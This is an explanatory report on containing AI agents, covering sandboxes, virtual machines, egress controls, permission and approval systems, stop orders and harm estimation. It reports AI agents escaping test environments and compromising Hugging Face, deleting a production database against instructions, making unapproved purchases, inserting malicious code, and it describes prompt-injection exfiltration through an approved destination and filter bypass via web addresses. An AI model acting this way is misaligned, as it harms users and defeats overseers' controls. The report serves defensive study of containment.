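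A container gives a group of programs their own files, their own list of running programs and, usually, their own network settings. Containers on the same machine normally share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts the containers can let a program escape its container. In 2019, researchers disclosed such a flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. Some operators therefore add gVisor, a layer that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself, so fewer reach the shared kernel.

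A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor, with help from the processor, separates the virtual machine from the host, which is the physical computer. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only the virtual machine, unless it finds a flaw in the hypervisor or a connection that somebody set up.

File-system boundaries and egress controls work alongside sandboxes and virtual machines. File-system boundaries determine which files an agent can open or change. Egress controls limit outgoing network traffic, usually through a firewall or a proxy, a program that all of that traffic has to pass through.

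| Boundary | What enforces it | What it leaves reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The operating system's kernel | Whatever the rules allow, and the kernel itself |
| Container | The kernel, sometimes with a layer such as gVisor | Files and connections inside the container, and the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | Everything inside the virtual machine, plus shared folders and network links |
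| File-system boundary | The kernel, or the settings for sharing folders with a virtual machine | Every file in the permitted folders |
| Egress control | A firewall or proxy | Every approved destination |

A boundary is stronger if the part that enforces it is beyond the agent's reach. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Only the two that operate outside the virtual machine's kernel would still work if an agent took full control inside the machine.

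Even a tightly restricted sandbox can reveal a lot about who runs it. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an environment with no outside network access except to the language models it ran on, and prompted it to find out what it could. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. It broke no boundary to do this, since it found the clues in ordinary settings and security certificates it could read. These clues would help an agent work out whether it was in a test, or help an attacker plan the next step.

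### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses different containment for three products, depending on what the agent needs to reach and what the user can be expected to understand.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on isolated servers. The container's files last for one session, and no code runs on the user's machine. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems, and its customers from one another. This setup limits the damage the agent can do, but it also prevents the agent from working on a project stored on the user's laptop.

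Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox lets it read files and write inside the project's workspace, but blocks network connections by default. Users saw 84% fewer approval prompts after Anthropic introduced the sandbox, because most work could proceed safely without approval. For the exceptions, a program outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a misleading instruction or a tired user can get a command run without it. Anthropic relies on users being developers who can read the commands they are shown.

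In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's passwords stayed on the host computer, and no program could grant an exception.

| Design | Blast radius | Cost | Dependence on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The container | Starting a container; no access to the user's own files | None |
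| Sandbox on the user's machine | The local workspace | Little delay | The user has to judge commands that need an exception |
| Sealed virtual machine on the user's machine | The shared folders | Starting a full virtual machine | None for single commands, but the user chooses what to share |

Anthropic's figures for blast radius need some qualification. A sandbox that lets Claude Code read widely protects files outside the workspace from damage but not from being read, so keeping them secret depends on the network block. A connector, which links an agent to an outside service such as email, extends the blast radius to that service, wherever the agent's code runs.

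Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic later moved the agent's main program onto the host and left only the code it executes inside the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors to the host, partly because some of them have to work with other programs there. Anthropic says that moving the main program had minimal impact on security, since the virtual machine still restricts the code. That is reasonable for code, but the local connectors now have the same access as other installed software, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

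The second design, a sandbox that blocks network connections by default, might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. It would have stopped the coding agent's command to Railway unless somebody had already approved Railway as a destination, as a developer who hosts a product there may well have done.

### When somebody is deceived

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by sending an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The email contained a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to send secret credentials outside the company. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

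Because the user had supplied the instruction, the model's safeguards were little help, as they are designed to catch actions that depart from what the user wants. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. But either a file-system boundary that hid the credentials or an egress control that blocked the destination would have prevented the theft. Neither control depends on what the user or the model believes, so deceiving them doesn't help the attacker.

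For the same reason, containment allows harmful actions as well as useful ones inside the permitted area. If the agent reviewing batch 12 can write to the firm's results folder, it could record a contaminated batch as clean, and every boundary in the first table would allow the change. Claude Cowork has a setting that lets the agent write files but not delete them, which would stop it from deleting the record but not from falsifying it. A backup the agent can't access would let the firm restore the correct result if someone noticed the error.

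An agent's work also leaves the sandbox by legitimate means. If an agent writes faulty code in a virtual machine and a developer installs that code on a live system, the fault reaches customers even though the virtual machine worked as intended. Harm can also persist inside the sandbox. Anthropic expects this to become a bigger problem as agents keep more memory and files between sessions, because a malicious instruction planted in them would load each time the agent started.

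Shrinking the permitted area would reduce all these harms but make the agent less useful, and commercial pressure favors a larger one. In a May 2026 account, Anthropic said that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access had since become routine. According to the company, better training has made failures less likely, while the damage that one failure could do has grown.

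### Approved destinations and home-made parts

A list of approved destinations doesn't always stop data from reaching an attacker. Claude Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its egress control allowed traffic to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could trick Claude into sending a user's documents through that connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. The egress control allowed the transfer because the destination was approved.

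Anthropic used to think of the list as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as granting every function the destination offers. If a firm approves a code-sharing site so that its agents can download software, the same approval may let them upload files, post messages and open accounts. The operator of a remote service can also change its functions at any time after somebody has judged it safe. Anthropic fixed its own case by also checking who a request belongs to, so the control now rejects requests made with anyone else's credentials.

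The failure was in a proxy that Anthropic had written itself, while the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's filter on requests all held. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had said whether to trust a project. Those flaws were also in Anthropic's own software around the sandbox.

Anthropic concludes that developers should use long-tested components where they can, because attackers have been probing those for years. The advice is sound, but its evidence comes from one company's products and shows only that nobody reported breaking the standard components there. Widely trusted standard software can still have serious flaws, as runc did in 2019. Developers also have to build some parts themselves to connect standard components to a new product.

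Isolation also makes it harder for security staff to monitor a company's computers. Many firms install software that monitors employees' machines for suspicious behaviour, but it can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs may not help much, because if misleading material has steered an agent into sending data out, they show only a successful, authorised request.

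### July 2026 and OpenAI's changes

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company first paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. The company restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly. Staff reviewed all other workloads (computing jobs such as training runs and tests) one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

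OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that execute code written by a model. The requirement also covers software that a model's output could compromise during processing, even though that software may not be designed to run the model's code. OpenAI also separated its riskier workloads from the internet more strictly. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one workload, or one service that supports it, isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

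OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A service that many sandboxes use can undermine all of them at once, much as a shared network connection can disable both protection layers in a chemical plant. OpenAI cut back standing privileges too, which are access rights an account holds even when no job requires them, so an intruder who takes over an account gains less.

OpenAI applies its strictest rules to all cyber-related work and to Astra, a model it had judged might be capable of critical cyberattacks. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and safety and alignment work was to resume first. The company reported great cost and delays to its research.

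OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which makes it easier to see what happens inside an isolated environment. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This could interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but it would be far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

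These are all requirements, some of which OpenAI had only started to implement in August. The company plans to have its models attack the new boundaries continuously in simulation. Results from those attacks would be better evidence of how well the boundaries work than the list of changes is, but the announcement contains none.

### Configuration faults or outgrown barriers

AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that in the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during an AISI test with internet access deliberately switched on. The model did this without breaking out of its virtual machine.

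Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, attribute the Hugging Face compromise to ordinary human mistakes, saying that OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and did not isolate the environment well enough to compensate. They object to reports that the models had "gone rogue" because they think this description shifts responsibility away from the operators. They regard much of the near-term risk as a problem of containment and deployment, and say that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers.

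Anthropic identified four cases in which Claude had a live internet connection by mistake during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but no barrier was in place to block access. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe, although a Claude model is not an ideal judge of Claude's conduct.

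OpenAI's failure was organisational as well as technical. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A faster response might have prevented the breach even without a better sandbox.

The opposing view is that models have become too capable for such barriers to contain them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls unless proper safeguards are in place. It expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the broader claim that recent progress has outpaced several practices for managing the risks of advanced AI.

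AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Open access was standard practice, and it became a problem because the models changed. Anthropic similarly reports that its more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

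A simple calculation shows how an unchanged environment can become unsafe. Suppose a sandbox has one hidden weakness, and let q be the chance that an agent finds and uses it in a single run. If n runs are independent, then:

chance that at least one run gets out = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 1,200 runs, roughly the number of agents in the OpenAI incident, and a q of 1 in 10,000, the chance of an escape is about 11%. If a better model raises q to 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 70%. At 1 in 100, an escape is practically certain. An operator who ran the weaker model could easily see no escapes and conclude that the sandbox was sound. Removing the weakness would reduce the chance to zero for all three models, so an escape in this example results from both a configuration fault and greater capability.

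Whether models are outgrowing these barriers depends on how many such weaknesses remain after competent people have done their best to remove them. The July incidents provide little evidence about this. The internet was already within reach in the AISI and Anthropic tests, so they don't show how strong a closed barrier is. The OpenAI incident is better evidence that capability matters, because the models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. But it is one environment, and OpenAI has since found plenty to tighten. None of these cases shows a model defeating a well-maintained virtual machine with no unnecessary connections.

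More capable models can also help defenders. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. A model that can find a hidden weakness for an attacker can also find it for the operator, who can then fix it before running the test.

Both views support the advice AISI (2026) gave in October, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. The views differ on how long a good configuration lasts. If the problem is carelessness, an operator can set up a sandbox properly and leave it alone. If capability is part of the problem, the operator has to retest the sandbox for every stronger model, and sometimes stop work until the sandbox is ready.

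AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, and began monitoring tests as they run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The work took several of its teams about two months, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Few of the organisations that now run agents could get that much help.

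## Deployment context, permissions and approvals

An organisation without AISI's resources can still choose which jobs to give an agent and what the agent may do in each. Stix and colleagues designed their framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions for these choices. They focus on an agent's circumstances because researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control and how strong those capabilities would have to be. An operator can decide whether an agent needs an internet connection without resolving either disagreement.

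### Three degrees of loss of control

The framework starts from a review of 130 works, in which Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 of the scenarios had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The resulting scale has three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt.

A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. For example, a coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category. The other four are "strict loss of control", which is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Stix and colleagues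 prefer to reserve the phrase "loss of control" for the two more serious degrees.

A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Stix and colleagues value lost electricity at $10,000 per megawatt-hour or more. At $10,000, a city that draws 1,000 megawatts would have to lose power for nearly six days to reach the threshold. An afternoon's blackout would count as a deviation, even if it killed people who rely on medical equipment at home. The scale may help a government set national priorities, but it is a poor guide to how careful the operator of one network should be.

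The 12 scenarios also can't show whether severity and persistence differ in practice, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. They acknowledge this and list severe but brief events as a subject for further research.

### A maintenance scheduler for a power network

Suppose a regional electricity company wants an agent to schedule repairs. The agent would read fault reports, rank the jobs, and propose when to take each power line out of service.

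The framework recommends deciding whether the deployment context is high-stakes, then tracing how a failure could spread to connected systems. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and complexity or lack of time makes the failure likely to escalate. The risk depends on the task as much as the setting. For example, an AI system that transcribes old military documents poses much less risk than one that selects military targets.

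A power network is critical infrastructure, so the company should treat the scheduler as high-stakes. Still, engineers have weeks to correct a bad draft of next month's schedule, but almost no time to correct an agent that operates the switches itself. Failures can also spread. If the agent disconnects one line on a hot afternoon, a neighbouring line may overload and disconnect too, pushing its load onto others. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses regardless of the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

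For each affordance, the company should ask whether the task needs it, identify every action it would make possible, and use permissions to block the harmful ones. It should then grant only the permissions the task requires (least privilege) and consider how much human oversight each permission removes. Under the framework, operators should also plan for more advanced systems that might persuade poorly informed users to grant further access.

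| Proposed access | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reports and sensor readings | Grant, read-only | The agent needs them to rank jobs |
| Crew calendars | Show only free and busy times | The details of appointments add nothing |
| Moving a job to another date | Grant, up to ten a day | This is the core task, and staff can reverse it |
| Deleting a job | Refuse, but allow archiving | Staff can restore an archived job |
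| Taking a line out of service | Allow requests, which an engineer must approve | A mistake could cut off customers |
| Remote control of switches | Refuse | Scheduling doesn't require it |
| Open internet access | Refuse | Staff can supply the weather forecast |

The calendar, archiving and internet decisions follow the framework's own worked example, an email assistant.

A cap of ten schedule changes a day limits how much damage can build up before anyone notices. If an engineer checks the calendar once every five working days, a faulty scheduler can misplace 50 jobs between checks, compared with ten if the engineer checks daily. Spending needs a cap on the total as well as on each purchase, because an agent that may spend up to $5,000 per parts order without approval could spend $200,000 across 40 orders.

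### Authorising a single action

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes an agent's technical ability, role and authority, which are easy to confuse. Technical ability is whatever the agent's model, tools and credentials let it do. Its role is the job its instructions describe, and its authority is what the company has decided to allow. A scheduler that asks to take line 7 out of service on Thursday morning may therefore have the technical ability to do so but not the authority.

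An agent instructed to "only schedule maintenance" may still produce a command outside that role. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, but in one case it made a purchase without asking. A payment system that required the user's confirmation would have blocked that purchase regardless of what the model did.

In Shajari's design, the company sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Software then works out how much authority the current evidence justifies, up to that ceiling. A separate check compares each request with the current limits and returns one of four decisions: permit, deny, hold until a missing condition is met, or escalate to a person. A permitted action also has to be feasible. For example, a crew can't install a replacement transformer before it arrives, even with permission, and a planned outage still needs approval when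 a crew is available.

The evidence can stop applying when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. If the company tested the scheduler only in ordinary weather, the results don't cover a heatwave, so the agent's authority should shrink during one, perhaps to drafting proposals.

An approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. For example, an engineer might approve Thursday's outage on Monday, and a heatwave might begin on Wednesday. Shajari's system gives the agent's authority a new version number whenever it changes, and every approval includes the number that applied when it was issued. The heatwave changes the agent's authority, so on Thursday the numbers don't match. The system rejects the outage, and the agent has to ask again.

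Shajari tested this on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy in force allowed $10,000 in normal markets. When the market moved outside the conditions the evidence covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent lost its authority to trade live. When the market returned to those conditions, the agent regained its $10,000 limit and its authority to trade live. In another test, the system blocked an action approved before such a change, and nothing reached the broker. Changing the dashboard's theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

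Given the same evidence, a more risk-tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a $5,000 limit. How much authority an agent should have therefore depends both on the evidence and on how much risk someone decides is acceptable.

The tests show that the software follows its rules in one simulated setting, but not that a company can list every condition that matters. If nobody recorded that the scheduler's evidence depends on the weather, the scheduler would keep the same authority during the heatwave. The check also can't withdraw an order that an outside broker has already accepted. To prevent the broker from accepting an outdated order, the broker's own system would have to check the version number as it accepts the order.

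Shajari also points out that companies restrain employees with more than access rights. Separation of duties, under which one person requests an action and another approves it, can be applied to agents by requiring independent approval. Professional duty and the fear of dismissal have no straightforward equivalent for agents. A second copy of the same model might not be an independent approver, because it could misread the same fault report and approve the outage.

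### Sending every action through one gate

An approval rule only works on actions that reach it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) compares everything a system can do with everything its controls cover. Abilities that no control covers are a risk, and McCann uses the term "theater" for controls on abilities the system doesn't have, such as a filter that searches an agent's emails for credit card numbers when the agent has no access to any.

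McCann wants the two boundaries to coincide. The agent's code could run any calculation but could not act directly. To act, it would have to write a structured request, which a single gate would either carry out or refuse. Requests to send a message, change a database or open a web page would all go through this gate.

Part of the case for this design rests on Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can answer any non-trivial question about program behavior correctly for every possible program. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every possible agent, whether its code will ever break the rules. But a computer can always check whether a request has the required permission, because that is a question about structured data.

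Rice's theorem rules out a check that classifies every program correctly, but not a cautious one that rejects any program it can't verify. McCann accepts that several imperfect filters together can be safe enough for many uses. The stronger argument for the gate is that a check can't stop an action that bypasses it, which is true regardless of Rice's theorem.

The more actions an agent takes, the more likely it is that at least one escapes monitoring. In McCann's example, monitoring covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act. If each action takes an independent random route, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes monitoring is about 63%. Real agents don't choose routes at random, however. A scheduler that repeats one monitored action may never take an unmonitored route, while an agent that is looking for one may find it much sooner.

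A companion paper contains 454 computer-checked theorems. They prove that in McCann's formal system every action passes through the gate, and that this restriction doesn't reduce what programs can calculate. The gate also seems to add little time. On McCann's own system, the median run took 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them.

The proofs don't show that the gate's rules are good. McCann states that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. If the electricity company's rules allow outages during heatwaves, the gate will approve them every time.

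The guarantee also covers only systems built this way from the start. Most existing agent frameworks let code act directly, and McCann says developers can't fix this by adding another layer. The guarantee doesn't cover people's actions either. The gate can check a message from the scheduler to a repair crew, but it can't control what the crew does after reading it.

### Permitted steps with an unauthorised result

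McCann describes an agent that is allowed to query a database, browse the web and send emails that pass through a filter. The agent retrieves sensitive data, writes it into a web address and opens that address, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. The data bypasses the filter because the agent doesn't send it by email.

McCann correctly argues that a single gate would cover this route, since the web request would have to pass through it. But the gate might not prevent the leak, because it would approve both steps if the rules allow database queries and web browsing. McCann's proofs show that combining two governed components gives a governed whole, which means that every step in the combination gets checked, not that the outcome is desirable. Preventing the leak requires a rule about the combination, for example that an agent which has read customer records may not then open outside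 addresses.

The power network has a similar problem. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts and has three lines that can carry 60 each. With any one line out of service, the other two can still carry 120. The scheduler requests an outage on line 1 for Thursday morning, and a second agent, which plans tree cutting, requests one on line 2 for the same time. If the gate checks each request against today's network, where all three lines are working, it approves both. With both lines out on Thursday, the third can carry only 60 megawatts, 40 less than the town needs.

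The gate could catch this by counting the outages it has already approved, but that check works only because somebody anticipated the combination. Nobody can anticipate them all, since an agent with 20 kinds of permitted action can arrange them into 3.2 million five-action sequences. Shajari leaves harmful combinations across several agents to future research.

### When approval adds protection

A person might notice a harmful combination that no rule covers, which is one reason to require human approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

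That figure doesn't show how well users reviewed the prompts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A user who approves 93% refuses 70, and those 70 could include all 10 harmful actions or none. A high approval rate would be expected if most requests are harmless. The more worrying evidence is Anthropic's report that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks.

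Reducing the number of prompts should therefore make each one more useful. The sandbox that cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% would reduce 100 prompts a day to 16. A user who spends half an hour a day on them would have nearly two minutes for each, up from 18 seconds. The 84% figure doesn't measure whether people use the extra time to read the prompts.

Anthropic also offers an automatic mode, in which a model reviews Claude's commands. The model blocks about 83% of commands that overstep Claude's task and about 0.4% of harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 commands overstepped, it would miss about two and wrongly block about four harmless ones. This review is useful as one layer of protection, but Anthropic doesn't regard it as a substitute for a sandbox.

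Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They mostly watch for signs that the work is going wrong rather than check each step. This can work for a long programming task, where a mistake may take a while to do harm, but it wouldn't have helped with the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Anthropic expects this kind of oversight to become less effective as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

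Approval is most useful when requests are rare and the reviewer has information the agent lacks. An engineer who sees the request for line 7 alongside Thursday's load forecast and every other planned outage has a good chance of catching the clash. If the same engineer also had to approve every change of date, the important request would be mixed in with dozens of trivial ones. Approvals also slow the work, as the gates in Luuk's simulation did, which is another reason to reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse.

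Stix and colleagues also ask whether an agent should be able to request more access at all. Such requests can make the agent more useful, but people may accept them without thinking, and each one gives a manipulative system a chance to persuade someone.

### Stop orders

Approval comes before an action, while a stop order interrupts work already under way. Perez argues that stopping a system requires a stop button and someone who has the authority to stop it, knows what evidence justifies doing so, and is in a position where others will take their warning seriously.

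Even a simple stop button can fail to prevent harm if nobody presses it in time. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone could press, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. An unnecessary sudden stop can also injure riders.

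Other systems are harder to stop. A chemical plant has to shut down in a safe order, and halting one train affects others on the line. Control of AI agents may be divided among several companies, and the agents may work around attempts to stop them. In the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

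A stop can also be much broader than anyone intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

The electricity company would need to decide in advance what stopping the scheduler means. Claude Cowork gives each session its own limited credential, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's. A similar arrangement would let the company cut off the scheduler while its engineers kept working. But the outages already in the calendar would remain, and crews would still turn up to carry them out. The stop order therefore has to specify which approved jobs go ahead, who contacts the crews, and who decides when the scheduler may start again.

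Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation could resume.

### Pressure to widen access

Stix and colleagues doubt that limits on access will last. As AI systems improve, companies and governments will gain more by giving these systems wider permissions and more important work, and those that hold back may fear losing to competitors. Even a careful operator would loosen its limits over time. Eventually some system would have enough capability and access to cause a disaster as soon as it pursued the wrong goal or had an ordinary malfunction.

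Anthropic's experience fits the first part of this prediction. It widened Claude's access to its internal services because, it says, it loses more and more by not deploying agents. Companies don't always yield to such pressure, though. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great, and OpenAI accepted serious delays to its research after the July breach.

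The second part of the argument is that once systems have this much access, most paths eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a malfunction will never happen. How soon that happens, if it happens at all, depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about a 40% chance over 50 years. If better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, starting from 1%, the total chance would stay below 2% however long the systems ran.

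Stix and colleagues have reason to doubt such a steady decline, because each new model or permission changes the risk again. They recommend repeating the whole assessment each time. If the electricity company replaced the scheduler's model with a more capable one, it would need to reconsider every row of the table, including the permissions that had caused no trouble.

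## Estimating real-world consequences from tests

When the electricity company replaces its scheduler's model, it will have test scores for the new one, such as the share of questions it answered correctly or of simulated tasks it finished. None of these scores is an amount of harm. To get from one to the other, somebody has to estimate who would attempt something harmful, which stages they would have to complete, how much the AI would help at each stage, and how bad success would be. For deliberate misuse:

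expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

As with the links between an output and its effect, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a small group wants to make and use a dangerous biological agent. It has a 0.9 chance of producing a workable plan, 0.2 of obtaining the materials, 0.8 of adapting the procedure, 0.1 of making the agent and 0.3 of using it as intended. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of success of about 0.0043, or 1 in 230. If ten such groups tried every year, one would succeed about every 23 years on average.

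A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the first factor from 0.9 to 1.0 and the total by only 11%, while one that doubled the chance of success at the fourth stage, from 0.1 to 0.2, would double the total. AI could also double the expected harm without making any stage easier if its availability led twenty groups to try instead of ten.

These numbers differ by type of attacker. Chan and colleagues expect people acting alone to gain mostly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can combine that help with shared skills and equipment. State programmes start from a high level, so their proportional gain may be small but still important. Insiders can bypass identity checks. Chan and colleagues recommend a separate estimate for each group, and warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory trials.

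### When the stages are connected

Multiplying the success probabilities of the stages gives the right overall probability only if each one assumes success at the earlier stages. Analysts often have only an average success rate for each stage, and people who get through one hard stage tend to be better than average at the next.

Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, while the other nine each have a 10% chance per stage. The average success rate across all groups is 18% per stage, and multiplying the two averages gives 3.2%. But 9% of groups would complete both stages, nearly three times that estimate, because half of the groups that reach the second stage are skilled, compared with a tenth at the start.

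AI may also help at several stages at once. In the five-stage example, a model that improved each of the last four stages by a quarter would multiply the total by 2.4. An evaluator who tested each stage separately for a dramatic improvement would miss this combined effect.

### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the harm formula to the danger levels that AI companies have set for their models. The companies word these levels so differently that outsiders can't easily compare them, so the paper uses expected harm as a common unit.

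Their cyber estimate starts from $500 billion of damage a year from cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, then estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause, how often those would succeed and what each success would cost.

For attacks on large companies, the success rate comes from a test in which a model tries to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to such a model would add 5,000 ransomware attacks on large companies a year. If 60% succeed at an average cost of $4 million, the extra damage is $12 billion. Across all ten types, the total is $67.9 billion.

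Most of this total doesn't depend on the test. About $50 billion comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, for which the researchers assumed the success rates. By their calculation, a model that never finished the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion of damage, so the test result can't determine whether a model exceeds their $1 billion reference level.

The 60% figure is also uncertain. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and an earlier evaluation of the same model recorded three successes in ten. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They present this sevenfold difference as an open problem. Using 8.4% would reduce the estimated damage from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

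The researchers then adjust the total for how people can get the model. Publishing the weights doubles it to $135.8 billion, while restricting access to vetted customers cuts it to $0.32 billion. These multipliers are guesses, but auditors can run the calculation backwards to get a target. To bring the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help offset three-quarters of the low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

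Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, the proposed cyber threshold doesn't use them. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, at a fixed computing budget. A single lucky run can trigger this requirement, even though the rule uses the lower end of a confidence interval to prevent that, because with the type of interval chosen, the lower end is above zero after one success. The rule can also miss a real ability, since a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

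Anterola and colleagues don't estimate the harm from AI that speeds up AI research, because no past events resemble it. They propose a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Using Anthropic's index of test scores, they estimate that the pace leading up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend.

### Whether the tightest stage limits the risk

Anterola and colleagues give no numerical estimate for biological attacks. Analysts can check cyber estimates against records of real incidents, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check against. Anterola and colleagues claim that an attack's chance of success is "bounded by its most binding stage". They consider the physical and hands-on stages the most limiting at present, so large gains in planning or information may have little effect on that chance.

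A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. In the five-stage example, the tightest stage has a 0.1 chance, so the total can't exceed 0.1. That bound is too loose to be reassuring, because the total is 0.0043 and could rise 23-fold with no improvement at the tightest stage.

The second part depends on a stage's chance of success before AI. If the group's chance of producing a workable plan was 0.3 before AI and is 0.9 with it, AI has tripled the total chance of success, from 0.0014 to 0.0043. Tripling the chance at the stage least likely to succeed would have had the same effect. The absolute increase is only 0.3 percentage points, but expected harm also triples, which matters if one success could kill thousands of people. Gains in planning are unimportant only if attackers could already plan well without AI.

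This affects the biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues sketch. It would require roughly a doubling of the overall chance of success, with the improvement concentrated in obtaining materials, preparing the agent and delivering it. A tripling that came entirely from better planning would not meet the threshold.

They acknowledge two other weaknesses in the argument. Attackers may have several routes through a stage. If there are two independent ways to obtain the materials, each with a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.36, which makes the overall chance of success 1.8 times as high. The physical barriers may also weaken as automated laboratories and biological design tools improve, so they consider the protection temporary and think it needs monitoring.

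### Tracing failures without probabilities

Sienicki and Sienicki instead use what they call failure-mode analysis. They ask what could start a disaster, how it could spread, which barriers would have to fail, and whether people could recover. They assign no probabilities, and they distinguish their work from the standard engineering method of the same name, which scores how likely and how detectable each failure is.

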